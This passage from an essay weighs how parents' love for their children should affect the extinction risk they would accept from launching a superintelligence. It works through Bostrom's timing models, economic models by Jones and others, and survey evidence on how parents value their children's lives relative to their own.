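Frankfurt admits that a lover's interests never fully coincide with the beloved's, because lovers care about other things too. The mother wants her son to live and also wants to live for centuries herself, and the gamble puts these wishes in conflict. Her love gives her a reason to refuse the gamble, but it doesn't follow that refusing is better for her.

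Quinn, in *The Reasons of Love*, a review of the same book, questions how selfless parental love is. Frankfurt says that parents generally value the good of their small children only for its own sake. Quinn suspects that this is true mainly where parents can save for retirement and rely on a social safety net. Where people expect their children to support them in old age, it would be surprising if they didn't also care about the children's welfare for that reason. He acknowledges that this is a factual question. Even if he is right, wanting support in old age couldn't explain why the mother refuses the gamble, because she wouldn't need that support if ageing stopped.

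### The parent of a dying child

Every position that gives weight to the mother's love also gives her a reason for caution, because her son is healthy. Consider instead a forty-year-old father with a healthy son of ten and a daughter of eight who has a disease that will kill her within a year. Suppose, unrealistically, that he decides whether a laboratory launches a superintelligence now, with a 10% risk that it kills everyone, or in two years, with a 5% risk. If it doesn't kill everyone, it will cure every disease and halt ageing.

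If only his own survival mattered, he should wait. That would halve the risk of catastrophe, and a healthy man of his age has well under a 1% chance of dying from anything else in the meantime. Waiting is also better for the world. Launching now means 800 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive. Waiting means about 520 million, of which 400 million are from the catastrophe and roughly 120 million are from other causes during the two years. But his daughter will die if he waits, and she has a 90% chance of surviving if he launches now.

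So both halves of Sidgwick's dualism favour waiting, but the father's love for his daughter favours launching. His love for his son also favours waiting, but an immediate launch lowers the boy's chance of survival by only five percentage points and raises the girl's by ninety. If the father cares about his children equally and considers only their chances of survival, he would need eighteen healthy children for their combined extra risk to equal her gain.

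An impartialist will say that he should wait, and that his daughter's death, terrible as it is, is one of many on either side. Those who believe in partiality can reach the same verdict, but only by appealing to other people's claims. To justify launching, the father would have to value his daughter's life above the lives of 300 million strangers, and nobody thinks ordinary morality allows that much favouritism. A father may save his own daughter from drowning before he saves other children, but he may not kill another child to get her a new heart. The limits may be stricter still for someone who decides on behalf of everyone.

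The part of morality that concerns his daughter, however, entirely favors launching. If parents owe their children special protection, he owes it to her. Other parents owe the same to *their* children, which gives them a strong reason to stop him but doesn't weaken his obligation to her. If every parent in his position acted on that obligation, children in general would be worse off. This is a version of a dilemma Parfit described. On Williams's view, the father could say that his daughter is his reason for going on, and that we are asking him to give her up for the general good. Williams thought morality shouldn't lightly require such a sacrifice, though 280 million additional expected deaths are a large loss to the world.

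Keller's account supports the father least. The girl is as valuable as he thinks she is, but the children he would endanger are just as valuable. A cure is not one of Keller's special goods, because it would do her as much good if it came from a stranger. Only he can give her a father's company and care during the year she has left, and he can do that without risking anyone's life.

Frankfurt's account offers everyone else the least protection. If the father loves his daughter, her need is already a reason to launch, and Frankfurt thinks we can't choose whom we love. To dissuade him, we could appeal only to other things he cares about, such as his son, or humanity if he loves that too. The idea that he should act with no thoughts at all is attractive in the riverbank case but alarming here, because we want him to have the extra thought of whether he is allowed to launch.

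Wolf doesn't think every reason of love is a good one. We may misjudge what is good for the people we love, as parents do when they spoil a child. We may also give someone more than is proportionate, like the teenager in her example who signs his trust fund over to a cult. The father isn't making the first mistake, since launching is his daughter's only chance, and she is worth loving. If he errs, he does so by sacrificing too much for her. Wolf defends acts of love that are somewhat worse for the world than the best alternative, but she can consistently refuse to defend one that endangers everyone.

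The cautious mother and the reckless father may have the same character. Suppose that a year after refusing the gamble, she learns that her son has a cancer no existing treatment can cure. She loves him as much as before and owes him no less, but she may now have a stronger reason to take the gamble than she ever had for her own sake. Millions of children die every year, so many parents are in her position, and an appeal to parental love would give them a reason to hurry.

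## How does counting children change the extinction risk a parent should accept?

A father whose daughter is dying has a reason to hurry, but most young children are healthy and can wait. We need two terms to work out how much caution healthy children add. The *break-even risk* is the probability of catastrophe at which taking the gamble and refusing it are equally good for the person concerned. The *care weight* is how much a person values one year of someone else's life relative to one year of their own. A mother with a care weight of 1 for her son would be indifferent between keeping a year of her own life and adding a year to his. The arithmetic is the same whether she values his life out of love, out of duty, or because it is part of her own good.

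Counting children makes little difference to the risk a parent should accept if the only choice is between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. It makes much more difference if a safer launch is possible later, because children are more likely than their parents to live to see it.

### Now or never

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view and counts only people alive today. In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If a launch succeeds, medicine holds everyone's *mortality hazard*, the chance per year that a living person dies, at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country. At a constant hazard, life expectancy is 1 divided by the hazard, or roughly 1,400 years.

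If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

The break-even risk is therefore 1 − 40/1,400, which gives Bostrom's figure of about 97%. He also allows for changes in quality of life. If a year after the launch is worth twice as much as a year now, the 1,400 becomes 2,800 and the break-even risk rises to 98.6%. He advises readers in the paper's preface not to fixate on the specific numbers.

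We can apply the same reasoning to an invented family in which a fifty-year-old father has 30 years left and his five-year-old twins have 75 years each. All the figures for this family are illustrative and based on Bostrom's formulas, but none are his.

If the father counts only himself, his break-even risk is 1 − 30/1,400, or 97.9%. Each twin's is 1 − 75/1,400, or 94.6%. If he values each twin as much as himself (a care weight of 1), the three of them have 180 years to lose and 4,200 to gain, so his break-even risk falls to 1 − 180/4,200, or 95.7%, about two percentage points lower than when he counts only himself.

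This is surprising only if we think of the children purely as something he could lose. They stand to gain centuries too. With *n* children and a care weight of *w*, the general formula is

*x*\* = 1 − (*L*ₚ + *wnL*꜀) / (*G*ₚ + *wnG*꜀)

Here *x*\* is the break-even risk, *L*ₚ and *L*꜀ are the years that the parent and each child have left without the launch, and *G*ₚ and *G*꜀ are the years they can expect if it succeeds. As *w* grows, *x*\* moves from the parent's own break-even risk towards the child's, but never falls below the child's. A father who valued each twin's years a hundred times as much as his own would still accept a risk of 94.7%. In this calculation, a gamble that is good for the parent and for each child separately is also good for the family as a whole, however much weight the parent gives the children.

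A father might object that he doesn't particularly want his children to live for 1,400 years. He wants them to grow up, have careers and perhaps children, and die old. Suppose he counts an ordinary 75 years for each child and gives no value to any years they live beyond that. The family's total after a successful launch is then 1,400 + 150, or 1,550 years, and his break-even risk is 88.4%. This is still very high because his own extra centuries make up most of the total.

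### How much are the extra centuries worth?

The results depend on valuing the father's thousandth extra year as much as his next one. Bostrom doubts that most people value their lives this way. Few would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails. He also tries models in which extra years gradually matter less, or in which people discount later years by some percentage for each year they have to wait.

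These changes make children far more important. The table gives the family's break-even risks on several assumptions, with a care weight of 1.

| What a successful launch offers | Father alone | One twin alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years, all counted equally | 97.9% | 94.6% | 95.7% |
| 1,400 years, with later years discounted at 3% a year | 51.5% | 29.1% | 36.6% |
| 100 further years for each person | 70% | 25% | 40% |
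| 20 years more than each would otherwise have | 40% | 21% | 25% |

When the possible gain is 20 extra years, the twins risk much more than their father for the same gain, because they have 75 years left and he has 30. The extra years would add two-thirds to his remaining life but only about a quarter to theirs. When the possible gain is 1,400 years, 30 and 75 years are both tiny by comparison, so the difference between them hardly matters.

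How cautious a parent should be therefore depends on whether an extremely long life is worth proportionately more than a fairly long one, a question that has little to do with children. What Bostrom calls the "full cup" stance denies that it is, holding that dying before about seventy is bad but living far beyond it is not much better. On that view, the twins could lose nearly everything that matters and the father's own mother could lose almost nothing. Bostrom rejects this view because he suspects that extra years after seventy seem unappealing only through their association with illness and loneliness, which successful medicine would remove. That is a good reply to someone who dreads a long old age. It is less convincing as an argument that the tenth century of a healthy life is worth as much as the first, which a parent could doubt while still wanting very much to reach 150.

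### Now or later

Few people who worry about superintelligence want to rule it out forever, so a more realistic alternative to launching now is launching later, when it is safer. Suppose researchers will eventually make a launch completely safe, and the father has a 30% chance of living that long and each twin 80%. To keep things simple, suppose also that anyone who dies before the launch gets their ordinary remaining years on average.

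Waiting is then worth 0.3 × 1,400 + 0.7 × 30, or 441 years, to the father. Launching now is worth (1 − *x*) × 1,400, so his own break-even risk is 68.5%. Waiting is worth 1,135 years to each twin, and so 2,711 years to the three of them together. Launching now is worth (1 − *x*) × 4,200 to the family, which gives a break-even risk of about 35%. Counting the twins roughly halves the acceptable risk, even though success still offers each person 1,400 years.

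An 80% chance of living to see the safe launch is probably too low for healthy children in a rich country. A fifty-year-old with only a 30% chance of surviving the delay would be well into his eighties when it ended, while the twins would be only in their forties. If each twin's chance is 95%, the family's break-even risk falls to 26%.

Bostrom treats the timing more carefully. In his model the risk falls steadily while researchers work on safety, and people go on dying in the meantime. The best time to launch, in years from now, is

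*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

The symbols mean the following:

- *p*₀ is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone.
- *r* is the rate at which that probability falls. If it falls by a fraction *g* each year, *r* is −ln(1 − *g*), so a fall of 10% a year gives an *r* of about 0.105.
- *m*₀ is the mortality hazard before the launch, which is 1/40 for someone with 40 years left.
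- *m*₁ is the mortality hazard after a successful launch, or 1/1,400.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once.

The formula comes from comparing the losses and gains from waiting slightly longer. Someone who waits might die before the launch and lose their chance of a very long life. If they survive, they face a smaller risk at the launch and have also lived through the extra time. The losses and gains balance when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). People with a high mortality hazard reach that point sooner because waiting is more dangerous for them.

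For someone with 40 years left to live, the best delay before launch is about eight months if the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year. If the initial risk is 50% instead, the best delay is about nine years. Bostrom points out that very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch, because fast progress soon removes the danger and waiting achieves very little when progress is slow.

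Suppose the family faces the same initial risk of 20%, falling by a tenth each year. If the father thinks only of himself, he should launch at once, because the risk is already below his threshold of 23.5%. Each twin should wait about six years, until the risk has fallen to 10.6%. The three together do best by waiting about 2.6 years, when the risk is about 15%. Compared with launching at once, this delay shortens the father's life expectancy by about 29 years and lengthens each twin's by about the same amount.

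### A grandmother who can't wait

The father may love his own mother as well as his children. Bostrom observes that grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, while younger people may want an earlier one for the sake of their parents and grandparents. He concludes that concern for relatives "might total up to roughly a wash". He is also unsure whether concern for friends would favor an earlier or later launch, because very old people have often outlived their friends and very young people haven't yet made many.

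Counting a single grandparent can change the decision in this model. Suppose the father's mother has nine years left. Her mortality hazard is 1/9, or about 11% a year, so she loses a lot from each year of delay. She would accept any risk below 51% to launch at once. If the father gives her a care weight of about 0.26, his concern for her cancels his family's reason to wait. He could value his twins' years nearly four times as much as his mother's and still decide to launch today.

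That result should make us suspicious of the model, and the reason for suspicion is the constant mortality hazard.

### Children rarely die soon

The constant hazard gives a man with 30 years left a one-in-thirty chance of dying next year. This gets his average lifespan right but spreads the danger evenly over it. In fact, he is very likely to survive the next ten years and much less likely to survive the ten after he turns eighty, so the constant hazard exaggerates what he risks by waiting a few years. The exaggeration is far worse for the twins, because a hazard of 1/75 means that about one five-year-old in eight would die before turning fifteen.

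The same problem affects the figures for the whole population. Bostrom says that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is just under 0.8% of the people alive. His constant hazard of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, is about three times as high. The true rate for people now alive would rise as they aged, but far fewer of them would die during a short delay than the constant hazard implies.

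To see how much this matters, we can replace the constant hazard with one that rises with age. Suppose it is 0.07% a year up to age 25, which is within the range Bostrom gives for healthy young adults, and then doubles every nine years. An official life table would give somewhat different figures, but this curve leaves a fifty-year-old with about 31 years, a five-year-old with about 73, and a woman of eighty with about ten, so it fits the family reasonably well. The rule for when to stop waiting stays the same, except that it now uses each person's hazard at their current age.

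| Who counts | Best delay with a constant hazard | Best delay with a rising hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Father alone | None | 9 years |
| One twin alone | 6 years | 30 years |
| Father and twins | 2.6 years | 15 years |
| Father, twins and grandmother, all with a care weight of 1 | None | 4 years |

Even the selfish father should now wait nine years, when the risk has fallen from 20% to below 8%. Counting his children adds another six years. His mother still wants to launch immediately, but her interests would cancel the family's reason to wait only if he gave her a care weight of about 3.6, not 0.26.

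The twins' delay is so long because an early launch would expose them to danger for almost no benefit. A healthy child's mortality rate is already about as low as it would be after a successful launch, and a cure for ageing becomes useful to the twins only once they begin to age.

This remains true even if safety research stalls. Suppose the risk falls to 7% over ten years and then stays there. Each twin should still wait about 21 years, until their mid-twenties, when their risk of dying begins to rise. A father who argues for launching now because the systems won't get any safer may be right about his own interests but would be wrong about his children's.

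These delays are based only on years of life. If a launch would also make life much better, the twins would miss that improvement in their youth, so the best delay would be shorter. They could also die while waiting, in a war or an engineered pandemic that superintelligence would have prevented. Assuming a steady fall of 10% a year for decades is also optimistic. Bostrom expects safety progress to be fastest soon after researchers have a working system to test, and to slow once they have solved the easier problems. In his models of that pattern, the best pause once they have such a system is often months or a few years. Those models also discount later years and give extra value to life after the launch, which explains some of the difference from the delays above.

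### Why cancelling out overall doesn't help the person deciding

Bostrom's suggestion that family feeling cancels out concerns a whole population, and may well be correct there. Suppose we add up what everyone wants, including what they want for the people they love. Each person's years then count once for that person and again for everyone who loves them, weighted by how much each of them cares. If young and old people *receive* the same total amount of care, everyone's years are multiplied by the same number, and the best launch date for the population does not change.

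If the father and his twins all have a care weight of 1 for each other, every year of anyone's life is counted three times. With the rising hazard, the best date for the group is still 15 years away, the same as if each were selfish and we added up their interests. But because they care about each other, all three now prefer that date, whereas selfishly the father would have chosen nine years and the twins 30.

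If the five-year-old twins decided when to launch, their love for their father would bring the date forward by 15 years. But the decision belongs to people who run AI companies, adults like the father, whose love for his children pushes the date back. The love that is supposed to balance his therefore comes partly from children who have no say.

Whether concern for children and concern for ailing parents cancel out for a particular adult depends on which relatives that adult has and how much they care about each. A developer with a newborn and no living parents has a strong family reason to delay and none to hurry. A childless developer whose mother has a terminal illness is in the opposite position. A parent with both a toddler and an ailing father may be torn, though the two concerns are unlikely to be exactly equal.

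Even across a population, the total care that people receive may differ with age. Suppose two parents each give both of their children a care weight of 1, but each child gives each parent only 0.5. Ignoring care between the parents and between the siblings, a year of a child's life is counted three times and a year of a parent's life only twice, which would favour delay. Evidence about real care weights might show such a difference. Bostrom finds a smaller effect in the same direction if society gives priority to the worst off. He supposes that the old are worse off because they have less life ahead of them, so the people they love, who tend to be younger, indirectly get some extra weight too.

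Parents may also never find the right moment to stop waiting. In a footnote on how pauses can go on indefinitely, Bostrom imagines that the people with influence are never very old or very sick, and that waiting for decades suits them. By the end of those decades, a new group has taken over and has its own reasons to wait. Young children make this more likely, because an official who delays until her twins have grown up may hand over to a successor with a baby. Each decision could be reasonable for that official's family, but if the delays continued, all of these people, including the twins, would eventually die of old age.

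### What Bostrom's critics said

Several readers raised concerns about families when the paper appeared online. One objected that ordinary people want things life expectancy doesn't measure, such as their children being happy and the world not ending. Bostrom replied that concern for children does favour longer timelines, other things being equal, while concern for parents favours shorter ones. He said the wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis of how to minimise extinction risk, which he had set aside.

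Another reader thought that a 96% risk might make sense for an eighty-year-old who didn't care about any younger relatives, but not for everyone alive. The same reader complained that the paper never estimates how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom gives an example in which people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years, but he doesn't say how probable this is. It might then make sense to launch in 50 years' time, because most people could expect to live that long, and the delay would lead to no more deaths than a delay of less than ten years would now. The missing estimate matters most for children, who have several decades in which such a breakthrough could come. If they could live for centuries anyway, they would gain much less from the launch.

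A third critic compared the person-affecting approach to the reasoning of someone who doesn't want to die and doesn't mind killing others to avoid it. The critic added that if earlier generations had thought this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and we might not be here. Bostrom had already told the first reader that he doesn't endorse the approach as a complete view but thinks it worth exploring as part of a more complicated one. He later told the critic that philosophers routinely work out what follows from different theoretical positions, and that this is usually healthy. The comparison is unfair to the person-affecting approach, which counts every living person equally. It better fits the selfish father, who is gambling with eight billion other lives, and counting his twins too does very little to answer the objection.

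Häggström, who calls AI accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances, also criticised the paper. He gave his age as 58, and on the constant-hazard model a selfish man of that age should favour an early launch more than most people do. His opposition illustrates that the model calculates people's interests, not their opinions.

Adding up years of life also ignores whether people die together. Bostrom notes that we could read the risk as the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill. For a parent with two children, a one-in-three chance that all three die then counts the same as the certain death of one of them chosen at random. Hardly any parent would be indifferent between the two. Some would prefer the single certain death because at least one child would survive, while others would prefer the one-in-three risk because a certain death would leave two people grieving.

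### Counting people who don't exist yet

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how long society as a whole should use an AI that raises living standards by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value slowly, with well-being rising as the logarithm of consumption, society should run the AI for 40 years. People would become 55 times richer if they survived, but the chance of extinction over that period would be about one in three. If extra consumption loses its value faster, on an assumption that many economists use, society should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%.

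In a second model, the risk comes all at once and a successful AI may also lengthen lives. On the more cautious assumption about consumption, the planner should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for faster growth alone. If AI also halves the mortality hazard, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the limit rises to 29%. Jones explains that extra years of life are in the same units as the risk of death, whereas extra wealth soon brings diminishing returns. Longer lives alone also justify a high risk in Bostrom's simplest model.

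Unlike a parent, Jones's planner gives nobody extra weight for being someone's child. It adds up the welfare of everyone alive at each date, including people born after the decision. In the first model, the number of people drops out of the calculation because each additional person has the same amount to gain and lose. In the second, children have the same stakes as adults because everyone has the same mortality hazard, whatever their age. Adding any number of children to either model would therefore not make the planner more cautious.

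Jones's model leaves out the possibility of waiting for safety to improve. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) extends the model to include pauses, and according to a 2025 correction, a pause can be the best choice on some assumptions. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones asks how much society should pay for safety. He starts from the premise that people would each pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing the risk from AI is worthwhile, even if future generations count for nothing. This case for caution is based on the interests of people alive now, whether or not they are parents.

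Some parents care about their whole line of descendants as well as the children they already have. An earlier timing model by Binder, which Bostrom cites, shows how much this could matter. Its only objective is to maximise the chance of survival, given the dangers of waiting and of launching. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the launch risk has fallen to *h*/(*h* + *r*), where *h* is the yearly danger from everything else and *r* is again the rate of safety progress.

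Suppose *r* is 0.105, as before. For the father's own survival, *h* is 1/30, and he should launch when the risk has fallen to 24%. For the survival of one twin, *h* is 1/75, and he should launch when the risk has fallen to 11%. But a large family line can outlast any of its members, and the main threat to it is human extinction. If that danger is 0.1% a year, someone who cares only about the survival of the line should wait until the launch risk is about 1%.

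*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) examines the same difference in an economic model. A purely selfish person has no reason to treat human extinction differently from their own death, since both end their life. Someone who cares about a whole dynasty does have a reason, because children can replace members who die, but extinction leaves no one to have children. Suppose the yearly chance of dying is 2% and the yearly chance of extinction is 1%. The selfish person discounts the future by about 3% a year to allow for both. The head of a dynasty whose size stays constant discounts it by only 1%, because births make up for ordinary deaths.

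Growiec and Prettner conclude that when people come to believe extinction is more likely, they discount the future more heavily and become less willing to invest in anything that pays off later, including protection against extinction. Caring about descendants doesn't prevent this. They think the main exception is a measure that people expect to work, because that expectation would lower the perceived danger.

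Their model implies, although they don't discuss it, that curing ageing would be worth nothing in itself if births replace every death and only the size of the dynasty matters. It would make no difference whether the dynasty's members lived for 80 years or 1,400, so no risk of extinction would be worth taking for a cure. Jones gets the opposite result because he keeps the birth rate fixed, so that longer lives mean more people. In one of his examples, lifespans double while the number of births each year stays the same, and a planner who doesn't discount the future would accept a risk of extinction of up to 50%. If births also fell by half, the population would stay the same size and the planner would have no reason to take the risk.

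So concern for descendants can justify either extreme caution or extreme risk, depending on whether longer lives would increase the number of people or only mean that fewer are replaced. Most parents don't think about their children in either way. The father of the twins doesn't regard them as replacements for himself. He wants these two children to live, and the birth of a grandchild wouldn't console him for the death of one of them. For him, the person-affecting calculation is closer to the truth, and his best reason for caution is that the twins can safely wait for decades.

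## How much do parents value their children's survival compared with their own?

The father of the twins gave a year of each child's life the same weight as a year of his own, but parents need not weigh them equally. Economists have tried to measure the weights parents use. They usually ask how much money parents would pay to make themselves or a child slightly safer and compare the amounts, rather than asking how many of their own years they would trade for a child's.

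### What parents say they would pay

The comparison uses the *value of a statistical life*, which is the amount people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. In an example from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Notice of Availability of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2024), 10,000 people would each pay $900 to reduce their risk of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $9 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $9 million. This doesn't mean that any of them would agree to die for that sum.

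Most official figures for adults come from the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs. Young children don't have jobs, so researchers rely mainly on surveys for them. James Hammitt and Kevin Haninger (2010) surveyed 2,018 American adults, including 967 parents of children aged 2 to 18. They asked whether respondents would buy safer food, produced with different use of pesticides, that would cut the risk of a fatal illness by one or two in 10,000 a year for one member of the household. That person was the respondent, their child or another adult. Starting prices ranged from $10 to $5,000 a year. The answers implied a value of $6–10 million for an adult and $12–15 million for a child.

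A consultants' review for the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2018) gives the ratio of child to parent values in this survey as 1.8 in one chapter and about 1.7 in another, and the Commission's 2024 notice gives it as 2. At a ratio of 2, a mother would accept an extra risk of death of up to two in 10,000 to spare her child a risk of one in 10,000. If this ratio also held for large risks, she would die to save her child from a 60% chance of death but not from a 40% chance.

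Other surveys have produced different ratios. Anna Alberini and Milan Ščasný asked 1,906 parents in Milan about deaths from cancer, respiratory illness and road accidents. They estimated €4.7 million for a child and €4.0 million for the parent, a ratio of 1.2, though the difference could be due to chance. Hammitt and Daniel Herrera gave 1,000 French adults a translation of the American questionnaire and got €6 million for a child and €2 million for an adult, a ratio of 3. They based this on respondents whose answers made economic sense. For example, these respondents would pay about twice as much for twice the protection, and didn't offer more than they earned. A conventional analysis of the French answers gave a ratio of 2.5.

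Shelby Gerking, Mark Dickie and Marcella Veronesi asked 610 parents in Hattiesburg, Mississippi, about hypothetical sun lotions that would reduce skin cancer risk. Parents would pay about $20 a year to cut their own risk of dying by one in 10,000 and $32 to cut a child's by the same amount, a ratio of 1.6. But skin cancer may develop decades after the sunburn, and people pay less for distant benefits. When the researchers adjusted for the delay, the ratio rose to 2.9. The answers to their leukaemia survey in Florida were much stranger. Parents would have paid $1,659 on average to cut a child's risk of death, but half would have paid $32 or less.

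*Valuing Children's Fatality Risk Reductions* (Robinson, Raich and Hammitt, 2019) reports that in the best surveys, parents value their children's survival 1.2 to 3 times as much as their own, with a midpoint of 2.1. That is a reasonable summary of a very small literature. Only the American food survey and its French successor found that payments were roughly proportional to the risk, and Hammitt co-wrote both surveys as well as the review. Proportionality matters because if a parent would pay the same $500 for any product labelled "safer for your child", however much it reduced the risk, the answer shows concern but is hard to convert into a ratio.

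Parents' purchases suggest a smaller difference. One study of bicycle helmets implied that a child's life was worth 0.7 times an adult's, but it assumed that every helmet lasts four years. If children's helmets last two years and adults' last eight, the child's life comes out as worth more. A study of car purchases put the two about equal. The published version of Robinson and colleagues' review gives a range of 0.6 to 2.9, with most estimates above 1.5. Kniesner and Viscusi, in *A Tale of the Tails*, describe the evidence from parents' behaviour as mixed, which seems fair. It is also unclear whether parents know how much safer a helmet makes their child.

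Mothers and fathers may differ too. In a survey of 432 married couples about heart disease, mothers would pay almost as much to reduce their own risk by one percentage point as to reduce their child's ($5.48 and $5.62). Fathers would pay $2.14 for themselves and $4.08 for the child. So a high ratio can mean that a parent puts little value on their own safety rather than that they are unusually devoted to the child.

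### From lives to years

These ratios compare whole lives, whereas a care weight compares years. A child who dies usually loses far more years than a parent who dies, so the care weight is smaller than the ratio:

care weight = (value of child's life ÷ value of parent's life) × (parent's remaining years ÷ child's remaining years)

According to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, an American infant can expect to live about 78.7 more years and a 48-year-old about 33.5. If a parent of 48 values the infant's life at twice their own, the care weight is 2 × 33.5/78.7, or about 0.85, which means they value each year of the child's life slightly less than a year of their own.

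That result depends on valuing a distant year as much as the next one. If people discount later years at 2% a year, the infant has the equivalent of 39.7 years left and the adult 24.2. Discounting reduces the infant's advantage because most of the infant's extra years are far away, so the care weight rises to 1.22. The table applies the same conversion to other ratios.

| Value of child's life ÷ value of adult's | Care weight, all years equal | Care weight, years discounted at 2% |
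|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (bicycle helmets) | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 1.2 (Milan survey) | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| 2 (near the middle of the surveys) | 0.85 | 1.22 |
| 3 (French survey) | 1.28 | 1.83 |

A care weight of 1 is therefore a sensible default, though the evidence is consistent with values from about 0.5 to nearly 2. This uncertainty has only a moderate effect on the break-even risk. For the father of the twins, if a completely safe launch is possible later, the break-even risk falls from about 44% to 34% as the ratio rises from 1.2 to 3. It is 68.5% if he ignores his children.

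The conversion assumes that parents value their children's lives by the years they have left, which implies that they would pay somewhat less to protect a teenager than a baby. Two of the surveys that the Consumer Product Safety Commission reviewed found that payments fell as the child got older, and two found no clear change. Blomquist, Dickie and O'Conor, in *Willingness to pay for improving fatality risks and asthma symptoms*, estimated a value of $14.1 million at age four and $3.7 million at thirty. That fall is much steeper than the difference in remaining years could explain, but the figures for children came from parents of children with asthma in nine states, and those for adults came from a separate sample in Kentucky.

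Adults don't value their own years equally at every age either. Based on the risks workers accept for pay, Kniesner and Viscusi report that the value of a year of life peaks at about $686,000 at age 54, compared with an average of $516,000. A parent's care weight could therefore change as the parent ages, even if their love for the child stays the same.

Applying these surveys to the gamble requires a bigger extrapolation, because they concern risks of a few in 10,000 and ordinary lifespans, while the gamble may involve a 10% risk and a life of 1,400 years. A parent might value the seventy years a child would normally have twice as highly as their own remaining thirty, and still have no firm opinion about how much it matters whether the child lives to 800 or 900.

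### What governments do with the figures

Robinson and colleagues report that Norway's finance ministry recommended using twice the adult value for children, and that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development suggested 1.5 to 2 times. US agencies have generally used the same value for all ages, but in 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted $13 million for an adult and $26 million for anyone under 18. A higher value makes it easier to justify the cost of a rule that protects children, such as one requiring more stable chests of drawers.

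The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Withdrawal of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2026), published on 24 February, withdrew the 2024 guidance that doubled the value for children and returned to one value for all ages. The Commission said that the evidence for the higher figure came from a handful of surveys, that other agencies didn't distinguish between children and adults, and that courts might strike down rules based on it. It also objected that the value of protecting someone would halve on their eighteenth birthday. The notice describes the doubling as part of a sensitivity analysis, a check on how results change under different assumptions, but the 2024 guidance used it in the main estimates.

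The objections to the evidence are strong, and the sudden drop at eighteen is hard to defend. But the withdrawal doesn't show that parents value their children's lives no more than their own. Kniesner and Viscusi, who opposed the doubling, support a single value partly for reasons of fairness, and a government can decide to protect everyone equally regardless of what parents would pay.

### The child in the parent's utility function

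Economists often need a model of the parent as well as a price. In the late 1980s, Robert Barro and Gary Becker proposed a *dynastic* model, in which the parent's utility includes the children's:

*U*ₚ = *u*(*c*) + *a*(*n*) × *n* × *U*꜀

Here *U*ₚ is the parent's utility, *u*(*c*) is the parent's utility from their own consumption, *n* is the number of children, and *U*꜀ is the utility of each child. The weight on each child, *a*(*n*), falls as the number of children rises. For example, if the weight is 0.5 for an only child and is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of children, each of two children gets a weight of about 0.35. The parent cares less about each of them than about an only child, but their combined weight is higher, at about 0.71. Each child's utility includes the grandchildren's utility in the same way, so if each child also has two children, each grandchild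 gets a weight of about 0.125 in the grandparent's utility.

Dickie and Messman (2004) found in *Parental Altruism and the Value of Avoiding Acute Illness* that parents with more children would pay less to avoid an illness. The model predicts this if parents with more children care less about each one, but larger families also have less money to spare for each child.

In this model, "utility" only describes what the parent chooses, so including the child's utility in the parent's doesn't prove that caring for one's children is self-interest. Suppose three mothers each give up a holiday to pay for a son's medicine. One can't bear to see him ill, one wants him to be well for his own sake, and one is tired of him but thinks she owes it to him. An economist could give all three the same utility function, although only the first is clearly acting for her own benefit. The weight *a*(*n*) measures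 how much a parent will give up for a child, but not whether the parent is better off for giving it up.

The same applies to the surveys. The parents in Hattiesburg said how much they would pay for sun lotion but not whether they were buying it for themselves or for their children.

### Counting the same life twice

If a mother's payments already reflect her care for her daughter, adding the daughter's payments may count the same benefit twice. Drawing on the economists Theodore Bergstrom and Michael Jones-Lee, Robinson and colleagues explain that this depends on whether the mother is a *pure* altruist, who respects her daughter's priorities, or a *paternalistic* one, who puts more weight on some things, such as safety, than her daughter does.

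Suppose a safety scheme is worth $500 to an adult daughter but costs her $600, leaving her $100 worse off. Her mother is a pure altruist who counts each dollar her daughter gains or loses as 50 cents of her own, so she counts the scheme as a $50 loss. Including the mother raises the total loss from $100 to $150, but the scheme was not worthwhile even without her. An analyst might mistakenly add the $250 that the mother would pay for her daughter's safety and forget that she also cares about the $600 her daughter pays. The analyst would then calculate a gain of $150 ($500 + $250 − $600) and recommend a scheme that both women should reject.

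If the mother cares about her daughter's safety but not her daughter's money, the extra $250 reflects a real benefit to her, and counting it can turn a loss into a gain. Analysts usually leave altruism out because it is very hard to distinguish people like her from those who also care about the other person's money.

A five-year-old has no savings and can't say what safety is worth to her, so what her parents would pay to protect her can stand in for what she would pay. An analyst can use that amount or assign a separate value to her life, but should add the two only after showing that they measure different things. Parents also adjust their own spending when someone else makes their children safer. Dickie and Gerking (2007), in *Altruism And Environmental Risks To Health Of Parents And Their Children*, used answers from 488 parents to argue that families partly offset public programmes to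 protect children by shifting their own resources.

A father deciding for himself can count each twin once, at whatever care weight he has. If he takes that weight from a survey and then subtracts more for the grief he would feel, he risks counting the grief twice, because what a parent pays for a child's safety may already include the wish to avoid it.

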